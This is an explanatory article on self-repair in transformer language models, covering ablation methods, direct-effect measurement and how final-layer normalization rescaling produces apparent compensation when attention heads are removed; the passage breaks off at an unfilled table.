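# Layer normalization rescaling and sparse neuron sets as sources of self-repair in language models

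## What self-repair is and how it is measured

Self-repair occurs in transformer language models, the kind of neural network behind GPT-2, Llama and most current chatbots. When researchers disable one component of such a model during a run, the prediction often changes less than the component's own contribution would suggest, because later components change their output in a way that partly compensates. Earlier papers called this backup behaviour or the Hydra effect, among other names.

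Self-repair matters mostly to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out from a network's internals how it produces its outputs. Researchers there rely heavily on ablation, which means disabling a component and observing how the output changes. Because of self-repair, disabling a component may have little effect even if that component contributed a lot. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single attention heads on general text and traced part of it to the model's last normalization step and part to small sets of neurons.

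### The residual stream and the logits

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. To compute these scores, the model keeps a long vector of numbers at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as the sum of the original embedding (the vector that stands for the input token) and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer computes its output from the current sum and adds it to the stream.

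The model has two kinds of layer, attention layers and MLP layers. An attention layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head moves information from one token's position to another's and adds its own output to the residual stream. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes an MLP layer as a two-layer feedforward network that processes each token position independently. Its hidden units are the MLP neurons, and each neuron adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to how active it is. GPT-2 Small, the model in which researchers first noticed self-repair, has 12 attention layers with 12 heads each and 12 MLP layers with 3,072 neurons each.

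At the end of the run, the model divides the last residual stream by its scale. This step is the final normalization, which is either LayerNorm or a simpler variant called RMSNorm. The model then multiplies the result by a matrix to get one number, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 1 to all 50,257 of GPT-2's logits leaves every probability unchanged. Rushing and Nanda therefore centre the logits by subtracting their average over the vocabulary at each position. Otherwise, a shift common to all tokens could be counted as repair of the correct token even though the prediction had not changed.

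### Three ways to remove a component

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. It is the simplest method and probably the crudest. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zero is arbitrary, since later parts of the model may rely on the component's average output as a built-in constant. They also found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

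Wang and colleagues instead used mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of texts. For a head that copies a name, the average over many sentences with different names still indicates that a name belongs here, but not which one. The information removed depends on the reference set. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names because averaging over their original sentences would have kept some of the information they wanted to remove.

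Resample ablation replaces a component's output in the original run with its output on an unrelated text, so the substitute is a value the component produces on real input. The drawback is variance from one substitute to the next. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) drew substitutes from 15 alternative prompts and still saw substantial differences between them. Rushing and Nanda use resample ablation for most of their measurements.

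These methods remove different amounts. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places them on one scale using paired true and false statements. A dose of +1 is the component's normal activation, 0 is the midpoint between the two statements (so the component no longer distinguishes true from false), and −1 is the activation from the opposite statement. Zero and mean ablation produce uncontrolled doses that vary from prompt to prompt. Self-repair figures from zero ablation and resample ablation are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same head.

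### Direct effect, and the formula

A component can help a prediction by writing something that later components use, or by raising the correct token's logit by itself. Direct effect measures only the second contribution.

The definition takes advantage of the residual stream being a sum. Write the final stream as r = C₁ + C₂ + … , with one term for each component. If the normalization scale stays fixed at its value from the undisturbed run, everything between r and the logits is linear, and the logit of the correct next token is

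logit = w · r + b = w · C₁ + w · C₂ + … + b

where w is the direction in the stream that corresponds to the correct token and b is a constant. The term w · Cᵢ is the direct effect of component i. It comes out in logits, and one logit is not small: raising a single token's logit by 1 while the others stay put multiplies its odds against any rival by about 2.7.

Ablation measures both routes at once, because everything after the removed component recomputes. McGrath and colleagues call the ablation result the total effect, a term from causal inference. In most layers and on most prompts, they found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large for a useful component, because ablation removes the component's own contribution and may also damage later components that depended on it.

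Rushing and Nanda turn this gap into their measure:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the ablated component's own direct effect. If nothing downstream responds, the two are equal and self-repair is zero.

In their worked example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token. Resample ablation replaces its output with one from an unrelated text, which usually has a direct effect close to zero on this token, so ΔDE is about −0.5. But the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is therefore −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means the rest of the model made up for three fifths of the lost direct effect.

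The measure can also take negative values, which need some care to interpret. In the table below, the second row is Rushing and Nanda's example, and the other numbers are invented for illustration.

| Direct effect of the head | Change in logit after ablation | Self-repair | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | no repair |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | partial repair |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | full repair |
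| 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.6 | overshoot |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 | downstream breakage |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 | partial repair of a head that opposed the correct token |

The last two rows have the same score but show opposite effects. A head with a direct effect of -0.5 lowers the correct token's logit, so removing it should raise the logit by 0.5. If the logit rises by only 0.2, the rest of the model has offset part of the change, which is ordinary self-repair with the sign flipped. When the direct effect is positive and self-repair is negative, the logit has dropped by more than the head contributed. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage rather than self-repair, since later components now do worse than before, and they leave it out of their study.

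The formula measures a discrepancy but does not show which component caused it or why, so the word "repair" suggests more purpose than the measurement supports. It also misses heads that work mainly by supplying information to later heads. Such a head may be essential and still have a direct effect near zero, so the formula would register hardly any loss or restoration. Rushing and Nanda describe this as a strong limitation of their work.

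### Parallel attention

One architectural detail turns out to be very useful for separating the sources of self-repair. In GPT-2, the attention layer and the MLP layer of each block run one after the other, so the MLP's input already includes whatever the heads of that block have just added. Some later models compute the two in parallel from the same input. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, write the parallel version as

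x + Attn(LN(x)) + FF(LN(x))

where x is the incoming residual stream, LN a normalization, Attn the attention layer and FF the MLP. The motive was speed (an earlier codebase had gained 15% in throughput this way). Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, adopted the same layout for every model in Pythia, a suite of open models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters built for research on how language models develop during training.

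In GPT-2, one MLP layer comes after the attention heads in the last layer and can respond if a head is removed. In a Pythia model, the last MLP receives the same input whether or not the head is there. Only the final normalization comes between that head and the logits, so any self-repair of the head has to come from the normalization.

### Where the idea came from

Wang and colleagues discovered the effect by accident while studying how GPT-2 Small predicts the last word of a sentence in which Mary and John visit a store and John then hands someone a drink. The right answer is "Mary", and three attention heads, which they named name movers, do most of the copying. To check that they had not missed any others, they ablated all three at once. To their surprise, the average logit difference between the right name and the wrong one, originally 3.56, fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to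 write the name once the first three were ablated, and Wang and colleagues labelled eight of them backup name movers. McDougall and colleagues, in *Copy Suppression* (2023), call this the first known example of self-repair.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. When they removed the same three heads, the preference fell by 0.28 from 2.57, or about 11%. The two studies had different starting margins, so their percentages are only roughly comparable, but both drops are small for the loss of the three main heads. Removing the three heads and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each group alone, as expected if each group partly compensates for the loss of the other.

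Self-repair does not require dropout, a training technique that switches off random units. Wang and colleagues had guessed that dropout was responsible, since a model trained with it might well learn to tolerate missing parts. But McGrath and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-family model trained without dropout. They ablated whole attention layers on 1,209 factual prompts (for instance, that Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of baseball) and measured the logit of the model's own top answer. When they ablated middle layers, where compensation was strongest, downstream changes restored roughly 70% of the lost logit.

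### The survey of single heads

Both findings came from narrow sets of prompts, and the second came from removing entire layers, which is a big intervention. Rushing and Nanda tested whether single heads show self-repair on ordinary text. They mainly used Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers of 8 heads, and ran it on 1 million tokens of The Pile, the large English text collection it was trained on. At each token, they recorded every head's direct effect and the logit of the correct next token. They then resample-ablated the heads one at a time, recorded the logit again, and averaged the results over all the tokens.

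They plotted the change in logit against the direct effect. A head with no self-repair falls on the diagonal y = −x, because the logit drops by exactly what the head contributed. A perfectly repaired head falls on the horizontal axis. Many heads in Pythia-1B fell between these two lines. Some of them were in the last layer, and since Pythia uses parallel attention, no other head or MLP layer could have compensated for their loss. Equivalent plots for Pythia-410M, GPT-2 Medium and Llama-7B show the effect in models of other sizes and families, although the Llama-7B plot used fewer than 1 million tokens.

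A head tends to matter on a small share of tokens and have almost no effect on the rest, so an average over all text mixes a few informative cases with a lot of noise. For the comparison across models, Rushing and Nanda therefore ranked the tokens separately for each head by its direct effect and kept the top 2%, or 20,000 out of a million. The resulting figures describe each head on the tokens where its direct effect most favours the correct token, not on typical text, and two heads in the same plot were usually measured on different tokens.

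With the filter in place, self-repair was common among heads in later layers, though it varied considerably between heads in the same layer. It appears late partly because the formula measures the restoration of lost direct effects, and early layers in the Chinchilla experiments had almost no direct effect, despite their large total effects.

The repair was also incomplete, since removing a repaired head still caused a small but noticeable drop in the correct logit. McGrath and colleagues had seen the same with whole layers. In every layer past the 13th of 32, compensation grew with the size of the loss but did not match it. This is fairly good news for researchers who use ablation to decide which components belong to a circuit (the subset of a model that carries out some task). Rushing and Nanda argue that importance is so unevenly distributed that even a sizeable underestimate seldom makes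 an important component look unimportant. Borderline components are easier to misclassify, and if repair is much stronger for some heads than for others, a researcher may well include or exclude the wrong ones.

Self-repair varies much more from token to token than the averages suggest. Rushing and Nanda plotted four heads of Pythia-410M on 5,000 individual tokens. Two of them, L22H11 and L20H6 (the name gives the layer and then the head), show self-repair on average, but on some tokens there is almost no compensation. On others, the measured self-repair is far larger than the head's original direct effect, so the correct token's logit rose when a head that had been promoting it was removed. The other two heads show no clear relation between direct effect and change in logit. This is unsurprising for a head with little direct effect, but L20H14 has a substantial one, and Rushing and Nanda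 suggest that in some heads of this sort the direct effect may be almost entirely repaired. They picked the four heads by hand, so the plots show how different heads can be but give little evidence of how often each pattern occurs.

McGrath and colleagues had reported a weak correlation between direct effect and ablation effect for whole layers. Rushing and Nanda suspected that removing a layer was too drastic and that single heads would give a cleaner relation, but they did not. A rule such as "late heads get 70% of their direct effect back" fails for individual heads, and Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear mechanistic explanation. Ahmad and colleagues call the 2024 survey the most systematic study to date, but they dispute its conclusion and argue for one underlying cause.

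The largest model in the survey was Llama-7B, which is small and old by the standards of 2026. In newer experiments, Gong and colleagues tested their method for finding backup heads on eight models besides GPT-2, from six architecture families, and Ahmad and colleagues studied four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it. But these studies address different questions with different measures, and Ahmad and colleagues compared their four models on a true-or-false task. The 2024 results are still the reference for how single heads behave on general text.

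## How the final normalization amplifies what remains

Any self-repair of a last-layer head in a Pythia model has to come from the final normalization, which rescales every residual stream to the same length before the model computes logits. If removing the head shortens the stream, the normalization divides by a smaller number, so the other components' contributions come out larger.

Rushing and Nanda had expected nearly all self-repair to come from attention heads and MLP layers. Interpretability researchers often ignore normalization or approximate it as linear. The linear approximation works well for many purposes, but it relies on a fixed scale, and ablation changes the scale.

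### LayerNorm and RMSNorm, step by step

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, proposed LayerNorm as a way to stabilise and shorten the training of neural networks. Given a vector x with d entries, LayerNorm

1. subtracts the average of the d entries from each entry (centring),
2. divides every entry by the standard deviation of the entries (scaling),
3. multiplies each entry by its own learned gain, and
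4. adds a learned bias to each entry.

As a formula:

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − mean(x)) / S + β, with S = √(Var(x) + ε)

Here γ holds the gains, β holds the biases, ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The rest of this section ignores ε.

A made-up stream with four entries, (5, 1, −1, 3), shows how dividing by the standard deviation can amplify what remains. The average is 2, so centring gives (3, −1, −3, 1). Dividing by the standard deviation, about 2.24, gives (1.34, −0.45, −1.34, 0.45). If a researcher removes one head's contribution of (1, 0, −1, 0), the stream becomes (4, 1, 0, 3), which centres to (2, −1, −2, 1). The standard deviation is now about 1.58, and dividing by it gives (1.26, −0.63, −1.26, 0.63).

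The head wrote nothing to the second and fourth entries, but both have grown by 41%. The first and third entries lost a third of their centred value when the head disappeared, and after the division they are only 6% below where they started. (Real heads make up a much smaller part of the stream than this one, so the real changes are much smaller too.)

*On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2023) shows that the length of the centred vector is √d times its standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore always leaves a vector of length √d. In GPT-2 Small, where d is 768, that length is about 27.7 for every token. S is therefore proportional to the length, or norm, of the centred stream, so a change in the norm changes S by the same factor.

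RMSNorm omits LayerNorm's centring step and divides by the root mean square of the entries instead of the standard deviation. Zhang and Sennrich (2019) proposed it in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* because they suspected that LayerNorm's success came from the scaling alone. Their models with RMSNorm performed about as well as those with LayerNorm and ran 7% to 64% faster. Llama 2 is among the models that adopted RMSNorm, according to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024).

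LayerNorm and RMSNorm are interchangeable for self-repair. Zhang and Sennrich point out that the two compute the same result when the vector's entries average zero. Adjusting the weights that produce the vector can make that average zero, and *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) gives an exact conversion for any LayerNorm that directly follows a linear layer. Rushing and Nanda note that rescaling works the same way in models with RMSNorm.

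### Folding away everything except the division

Centring, gains and biases do the same thing to every input, so a researcher can merge them into neighbouring weight matrices without changing the model's predictions. Elhage and colleagues describe this procedure, called folding, and *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the formulas.

Centring is a linear operation that removes the part of the stream lying along the vector of all ones. Stolfo and colleagues centre the weights with which MLP neurons write to the stream, since the next LayerNorm removes whatever a neuron writes along that direction. The gains multiply each entry of the normalized stream separately, which is equivalent to rescaling the columns of the unembedding matrix (the matrix that turns the normalized stream into logits). The bias passes through the same matrix and adds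 a constant to each token's logit. Subtracting the average row of the unembedding matrix from every row produces centred logits.

Once all this is folded in, the logit of a token t is

logitₜ = (uₜ · r) / S + bₜ

where r is the final residual stream, uₜ is the token's direction after folding, and bₜ is its constant. Only S makes this formula nonlinear, because S itself depends on r. The direction w that defined direct effects earlier is u/S for the correct token, with S taken from the undisturbed run.

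LayerNorm computes S afresh from whatever stream it receives, including one that a researcher has just altered. Batch normalization, an older method, estimates averages and variances during training and then keeps them fixed when the model is in use. Elhage and colleagues point out that it can therefore be folded completely into the adjacent weights. Removing a head from a model with batch normalization could not change the scale, so this kind of self-repair could not happen.

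Experiments on models without any LayerNorm fit this account. *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* describes how fine-tuning can remove every LayerNorm from all the GPT-2 models with only a small rise in validation loss (0.03 for GPT-2 XL, the largest). In an ordinary GPT-2 Small, a head's direct effect calculated from the linear formula differs from its direct effect measured by intervention. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, a post on the same work, reports that this discrepancy vanishes once the LayerNorms are removed.

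Transformers also normalize the residual stream before each attention and MLP layer. An ablation can change those scales too, but they affect only the inputs to later components. In a parallel model, no later attention or MLP layer reads the output of a last-layer head, so such a head is the simplest case to work through.

### How the logit changes

Suppose a researcher ablates such a head and the stream changes from r to r + ΔH, where ΔH is the substitute output minus the original one. The scale changes from S to S'. Leaving out the constant b for the moment, the new logit of the correct token is

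logit' = u · (r + ΔH) / S'

Multiplying and dividing by S gives

logit' = (S/S') × (u · r / S + u · ΔH / S)

The first term in the brackets is the original logit. The second is the change in the head's direct effect, ΔDE, which Rushing and Nanda always measure with the original scale. With g = S/S', the rescaling ratio, this becomes

logit' = g × (logit + ΔDE)

and subtracting the original logit gives the formula that Rushing and Nanda derive:

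Δlogit = (g − 1) × logit + g × ΔDE

If g is above 1, the first term amplifies the original logit, while the second makes the effect of losing the head slightly worse. The first term usually outweighs the second, because the full logit of a correct token tends to be much larger than any one head's direct effect.

Self-repair is Δlogit − ΔDE, so one more subtraction leaves

self-repair = (g − 1) × (logit + ΔDE)

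The sum in the second bracket is the logit that would result from removing the head without changing the scale. Rescaling therefore adds back a fixed percentage of that logit, however large the loss.

For example, suppose the correct token has a logit of 12, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on it, the substitute has no direct effect, and g is 1.02. Then ΔDE is −0.5, and with a frozen scale the logit would fall to 11.5. Rescaling multiplies that by 1.02, which gives 11.73. The logit therefore falls by 0.27 instead of 0.5, so self-repair is 0.23, and a 2% change in scale makes up for almost half of the head's direct effect.

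Rushing and Nanda use the same ratio to show why such a small rescaling matters. In many models, a head's direct effect counts as large when it exceeds 1, and it rarely reaches 4, but the logits of two tokens can differ by 10 or more. Rescaling by 1.02 widens a gap of 10 by 0.2, a nontrivial share of a typical direct effect.

In the first example, repair is complete when g × 11.5 = 12, so the ratio g must be 12/11.5, or about 1.043. Any larger ratio gives the correct token a higher logit than it had before the ablation. In general, the ratio needed for complete repair is the original logit divided by the logit without the head's contribution. The following invented cases all assume that the substitute has no direct effect.

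| Original logit | Direct effect of the head | Self-repair at g = 1.02 | Share of the direct effect restored | Ratio for full repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 238% | 1.008 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 46% | 1.043 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.20 | 10% | 1.200 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 14% | 1.143 |

In the first three rows, self-repair hardly changes, but the share restored ranges from 10% to well over 200%. So even if every head in a model had the same rescaling ratio, no single percentage would describe how much of their direct effects was restored. The first row also shows one ordinary way that removing a head can raise a logit it promoted, an effect Rushing and Nanda observed on some tokens. This can happen whenever the prediction is confident and the head contributes only a small part of it.

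The constant b makes a small correction necessary. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) separates it out for GPT-2: the bias of the final LayerNorm gives each token a fixed bonus or penalty that does not depend on the input, and tokens with a large penalty tend to be improbable. The normalization adds this constant after the division, so g does not multiply it. The exact expression is

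self-repair = (g − 1) × (logit − b + ΔDE)

The derivation by Rushing and Nanda leaves b out, and the worked numbers here set it to zero.

For a head in an earlier layer, the brackets contain any changes in the direct effects of later components as well as ΔDE, and g multiplies both.

### When the scale falls

None of this explains why g should be above 1, since removing a vector from a sum can make the sum longer if that vector pointed against the others.

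Zero ablation is the easiest case. Write h for the head's output, with the stream and the head both centred. The squared norm of the stream without the head is

‖r − h‖² = ‖r‖² − 2‖r‖‖h‖cos θ + ‖h‖²

where θ is the angle between the head's output and the full stream. The norm falls only if the middle term is larger than the last one, that is, if

cos θ > ‖h‖ / (2‖r‖)

In words, the cosine has to exceed half the ratio of the head's norm to the stream's norm.

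Suppose the stream has a norm of 100 and the head's output has a norm of 10. The threshold is a cosine of 0.05. If the actual cosine is 0.3, the squared norm drops from 10,000 to 9,500, so the norm drops to about 97.5 and g is about 1.026.

The stream r already contains h, which makes the threshold easier to pass. If the head's output were perpendicular to the sum of the other components' outputs, its cosine with the full stream would still be 0.1 in this example, twice the threshold. Zero ablation lengthens the stream only when the head's output points partly opposite to the rest of the stream.

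Resample ablation replaces the head's output with another vector. If that vector also has a norm of 10 and is perpendicular to what remains of the stream, the squared norm goes back up from 9,500 to 9,600, and g is about 1.021 instead of 1.026. Perpendicularity is a natural starting assumption because two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

The next table repeats both calculations for other angles, with the same norms.

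| Cosine between head and stream | g, zero ablation | g, resample ablation | Relation of the head to the rest of the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.026 | 1.021 | aligned |
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 1.000 | perpendicular |
| 0.05 | 1.000 | 0.995 | slightly opposed |
| −0.3 | 0.967 | 0.962 | strongly opposed |

Zero ablation can shrink the stream merely because it removes a vector. Resample ablation with a substitute of equal length avoids this effect, so the ratio exceeds 1 only if the original output was better aligned with the other components than the substitute is. A ratio above 1 is therefore more informative under resampling, because it indicates that the head and the other components were writing in similar directions. However, real substitutes may not be perpendicular to the stream. If a head writes much the same thing on every text, a resampled output will preserve part of the original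 alignment, and the scale will change less.

The effect of mean ablation on the scale is harder to predict. The mean of a head's outputs is never longer than those outputs are on average, and it is usually shorter because the parts that vary between texts cancel out. It therefore usually adds less length than a resampled output does. The mean also keeps whatever the head writes on all texts, and if that part points in the same direction as the stream, the scale falls less than it would under zero ablation.

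Rushing and Nanda offer a possible reason for the alignment. If a head strongly promotes the correct next token, other components probably promote it too, so their outputs point in partly the same direction. The substitute comes from an unrelated text and is unlikely to share that direction. They add that selecting tokens on which the head has a high direct effect exaggerates the tendency, because other components are most likely to agree with the head on those tokens. Most of the measurements come from the top 2% of tokens by direct effect, so the ratios on ordinary tokens may well be closer to 1.

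Ablating a late head can also reduce the norm more than ablating an early one. Rushing and Nanda cite Heimersheim and Turner's earlier finding that the norm of the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer, which requires later components to write larger vectors than earlier ones. Rushing and Nanda consider it unsurprising that ablating a last-layer head can cut the norm by around 5%, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.053. In the example with a logit of 12 and a direct effect of 0.5, that ratio would more than restore the original logit.

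The choice of ablation can change the measured self-repair even when the lost direct effect is identical. With the logit and direct effect from that example and a cosine of 0.3, zero ablation gives a self-repair of about 0.30, or 60% of the lost direct effect, while resample ablation gives about 0.24, or 47%.

A head's alignment with the stream is also separate from its direct effect on the correct token. The direct effect depends only on the direction u, while the norm depends on all directions. A head can promote the correct token even if most of its output lies in directions unrelated to that token. Two heads with the same direct effect can therefore have quite different rescaling ratios.

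### What a common multiplier can and cannot do

Each token position has only one S, so the normalization multiplies all 50,000 or so centred logits by the same g (leaving aside the constants b). Multiplying every logit by 1.02 has the same effect on the probabilities as lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to about 0.98. Chatbot software commonly divides the logits by the temperature to make the output more or less random. A lower temperature concentrates probability on the tokens that already had the highest logits.

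Rescaling can restore the size of a logit, but it cannot recover what the head contributed. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 12 and a rival has 11.7, and the head adds 0.5 to the correct token and nothing to the rival. Without the head, and with a frozen scale, the correct token would have 11.5 and the rival 11.7, so the model would rank the rival first. Rescaling by a ratio of 1.02 raises these logits to 11.73 and 11.93. By the formula, this restores nearly half of the head's direct effect on the correct token. But the rival is still ahead, and its lead has grown slightly, from 0.200 to 0.204.

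A positive multiplier cannot change which of two tokens has the higher logit or turn a negative logit positive. Any change in the ranking has to come from the loss of the head itself or from another component's response. The one minor exception is that two nearly tied tokens with different constants could swap places, because g does not multiply b.

Measuring the difference between two logits gives different results from measuring the correct token's logit alone. Rescaling multiplies the difference by g, just as it multiplies the logits, so it helps most when the correct token is already far ahead. If the correct token leads by 10 and the head supplied 0.5 of that lead, removing the head with the scale frozen leaves 9.5, and rescaling by a ratio of 1.02 brings the lead back to 9.69. This is real repair, because the correct token's lead has grown. If the original lead was 0.6, removing the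 head leaves only 0.1, and rescaling adds only 0.002.

Unlike rescaling, the backup name movers in GPT-2 Small changed the residual stream's direction by writing the missing name. If no other component had written the name, the normalization would have had nothing to amplify.

Some neurons affect predictions almost entirely through the LayerNorm scale, so they provide independent evidence of what a common multiplier does. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, studied a final-layer neuron with large output weights but hardly any direct effect on the logits. When they raised its activation, the scale increased sharply and the predictions became less certain, but the ranking of the predicted tokens stayed largely the same. They called it an entropy neuron, because entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. They also found an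 anti-entropy neuron, which lowered the scale and made the predictions more certain.

Stolfo and colleagues found that entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small write nearly all of their output to about a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions, which have almost no influence on any logit after unembedding. The neurons therefore add length to the stream and almost nothing else. To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average, once with the LayerNorm denominator free to change and once with it held fixed. Fixing the denominator made the effect on the model's loss much smaller for six entropy neurons, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons.

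Entropy neurons appear in models of up to 7 billion parameters, but the share of their effect that passes through the normalization scale varies, from about 80% in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2 to about 40% in Pythia and Gemma. The result for the random neurons shows that removing a component does not always change the scale enough to matter. The component has to account for a noticeable part of the residual stream's norm.

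The multiplier applies to whatever logit is left, so it makes a negative logit more negative. A centred logit is negative if the model scores a token below the vocabulary average. Suppose the correct token has a logit of −2 and the head contributes 0.5. Without the head the logit is −2.5, and a ratio of 1.02 lowers it to −2.55. Self-repair is then −0.05, which counts as what Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage, although the only cause is the same rescaling that helped in the earlier examples.

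Heads that lower the correct token's logit are another case where a ratio above 1 does not compensate. If the logit is 12 and a head has a direct effect of −0.5, removing the head raises the logit to 12.5. Compensation would bring it back down, but a ratio of 1.02 raises it further, to 12.75. The normalization can compensate here only if removing the head makes the stream longer, so that g falls below 1. This can happen if the head's output pointed against the rest of the stream, as in the last row of the table of angles, where zero ablation gives a ratio of 0.967 and would lower the logit to about 12.1.

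Whether rescaling compensates for a lost head therefore depends on the sign of the remaining logit and on the angle between the head's output and the residual stream. Nothing in the normalization responds specifically to the missing head. Rushing and Nanda came to regard this part of self-repair as a side effect of how ablation changes the norm of the stream, though they had at first assumed that models repaired themselves on purpose.

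## Measured rescaling and what happens when the scale is frozen

The normalization scale can mathematically rise or fall when a head is removed, so the amount of rescaling in real models has to be measured. Rushing and Nanda isolated its effect by freezing other quantities, or holding them at their values from the undisturbed run. They ablated a head and froze the outputs of all later heads and MLP layers, so that only the normalization scale, the number the model divides by, could change. Then they froze the scale as well. The logit recovered significantly more when the scale could change.

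### Scale ratios for single heads

Rushing and Nanda looked closely at L11H2, a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, because it shows the effect well. They ablated it over 1 million tokens of The Pile, kept the 2% of tokens on which it had the highest direct effect, and computed the rescaling ratio S/S' for each.

| Ablation | Tokens with a ratio above 1 | Remaining tokens, out of about 20,000 |
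|---|---|---|
| Zero | 100% | 0 |
| Mean | 98.75% | about 250 |
| Resample | 90.66% | about 1,870 |

As expected from the geometry, the stream shrinks less often when the substitute adds back more length. The resample figure is therefore the best evidence that this head usually writes in a similar direction to the other components.

The percentages are shares of tokens, so a ratio of 1.001 counts as much as one of 1.05. They also come from a hand-picked head, on tokens where other components are especially likely to agree with it. They show that the effect is real and very consistent for this head, but they are not an estimate for heads in general.

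Rushing and Nanda also zero-ablated a second head from the same layer. They call it L11H10 in the text and L11H0 in the plot's caption, so it is unclear which head it was. On some tokens, the ratio was large enough that ablation raised the correct token's logit even though the head's direct effect on that token was positive. Because Pythia-160M uses parallel attention, only the scale could have raised the logit. Someone who looked only at the ablation result would conclude that the head had been hurting the prediction.

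This shrinkage also occurs without the filter on direct effect. Rushing and Nanda plotted the norm of the residual stream after ablating L11H0 on unfiltered tokens. Zero ablation still clearly reduced the norm, and by more than the other two methods did.

The choice of ablation matters much less for some heads than for others. In GPT-2 Small, zero ablation of L11H3 changed the scale far more than mean or resample ablation did. For another head in that layer (L11H11 in the text, L11H10 in the caption), all three methods gave similar ratios. Rushing and Nanda do not explain why the heads differ. One plausible reason is that some heads write a large constant vector on every text, which only zero ablation deletes.

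The GPT-2 ratios are also harder to interpret than the Pythia ones, because GPT-2's last MLP layer can respond to the ablation and change the final scale as well.

### Freezing every scale in GPT-2 Small

In GPT-2 Small, other heads appear to take over when the three name movers are gone, but rescaling might produce that appearance by itself.

Gong and colleagues had reason to worry about this because their method identifies backup heads by an increase in their effect on the output. They ablate a head in the intact model and measure how much the output changes, then remove the three name movers, ablate the same head again, and check whether the change is larger. A backup should matter more once the heads it backs up are missing. But if removing the name movers reduces the norm of the residual stream, every remaining head has a larger effect, and all of them might look slightly like backups.

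To rule this out, Gong and colleagues recorded the average and the denominator at each of GPT-2 Small's 25 LayerNorms (two per block and one at the end) during a run without ablation. They then repeated the ablated runs using the recorded denominators instead of recomputing them. To check the setup, they replayed the recorded values in a run without ablation and reproduced the original logits to within 0.001.

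AUC measures the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The method scored 0.941 with the normalizations running freely and 0.983 with their denominators frozen. The test has 8 documented backups and 133 other heads, which makes 1,064 pairs of a backup and another head, so the number of pairs in the wrong order dropped from about 63 to about 18.

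When the scales were frozen, the backups kept 81% of their growth (0.062 instead of 0.076, in the units of the method's score), while average growth among the other heads fell from about zero to −0.030. Rescaling had therefore been reducing the difference between backups and other heads by adding growth to heads that were not backups. Freezing the scales would have removed the backup signal if rescaling had been producing it.

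The missing 0.19 does not isolate the final normalization's share of self-repair. Gong and colleagues froze all 25 LayerNorms, which also changes the backup heads' inputs. The score is also a squared magnitude, so scaling every logit up by 2% raises it by about 4%. Finally, they used zero ablation, the type of ablation that disturbs the norm most.

Gong and colleagues also measured how much the heads contributed to the model's preference for the right name, using the final scale from each run. The eight backups together contributed 0.57 before the ablation and 1.68 after it. These figures include rescaling, but for rescaling alone to produce the increase, the scale would have to fall to about a third of its original value. The other 133 heads went from −0.77 to +0.39, and multiplying by a positive number can't change the sign. On this task, then, the surviving heads do write something different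 after the ablation, and normalization plays a minor role.

### An audit of the final scale in larger models

Ahmad and colleagues face a similar objection in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They study single units, mostly MLP neurons, that work against the model's answer when it classifies a statement as true or false. When they replace the signal from one or two important upstream neurons with its opposite, many of these units work against the answer less, and some begin to support it. The objection is that the final normalization might explain this change.

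If it did, every unit's contribution would simply be multiplied by g, and so

change in contribution = (g − 1) × original contribution

This makes two testable predictions. First, a unit that opposes the answer should never switch to supporting it, because the multiplier g is positive. Second, if g is above 1, the unit should oppose the answer more strongly, but Ahmad and colleagues observed the reverse.

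The table gives the ratio of the clean scale to the scale after the intervention, measured at the answer position on 50 pairs of statements in each of three models. The natural dose sets the upstream neurons to the values they have on the opposite statement. The fourfold dose moves them four times as far, well beyond the values they would normally take.

| Model | Statements | g, natural dose | g, fourfold dose |
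|---|---|---|---|
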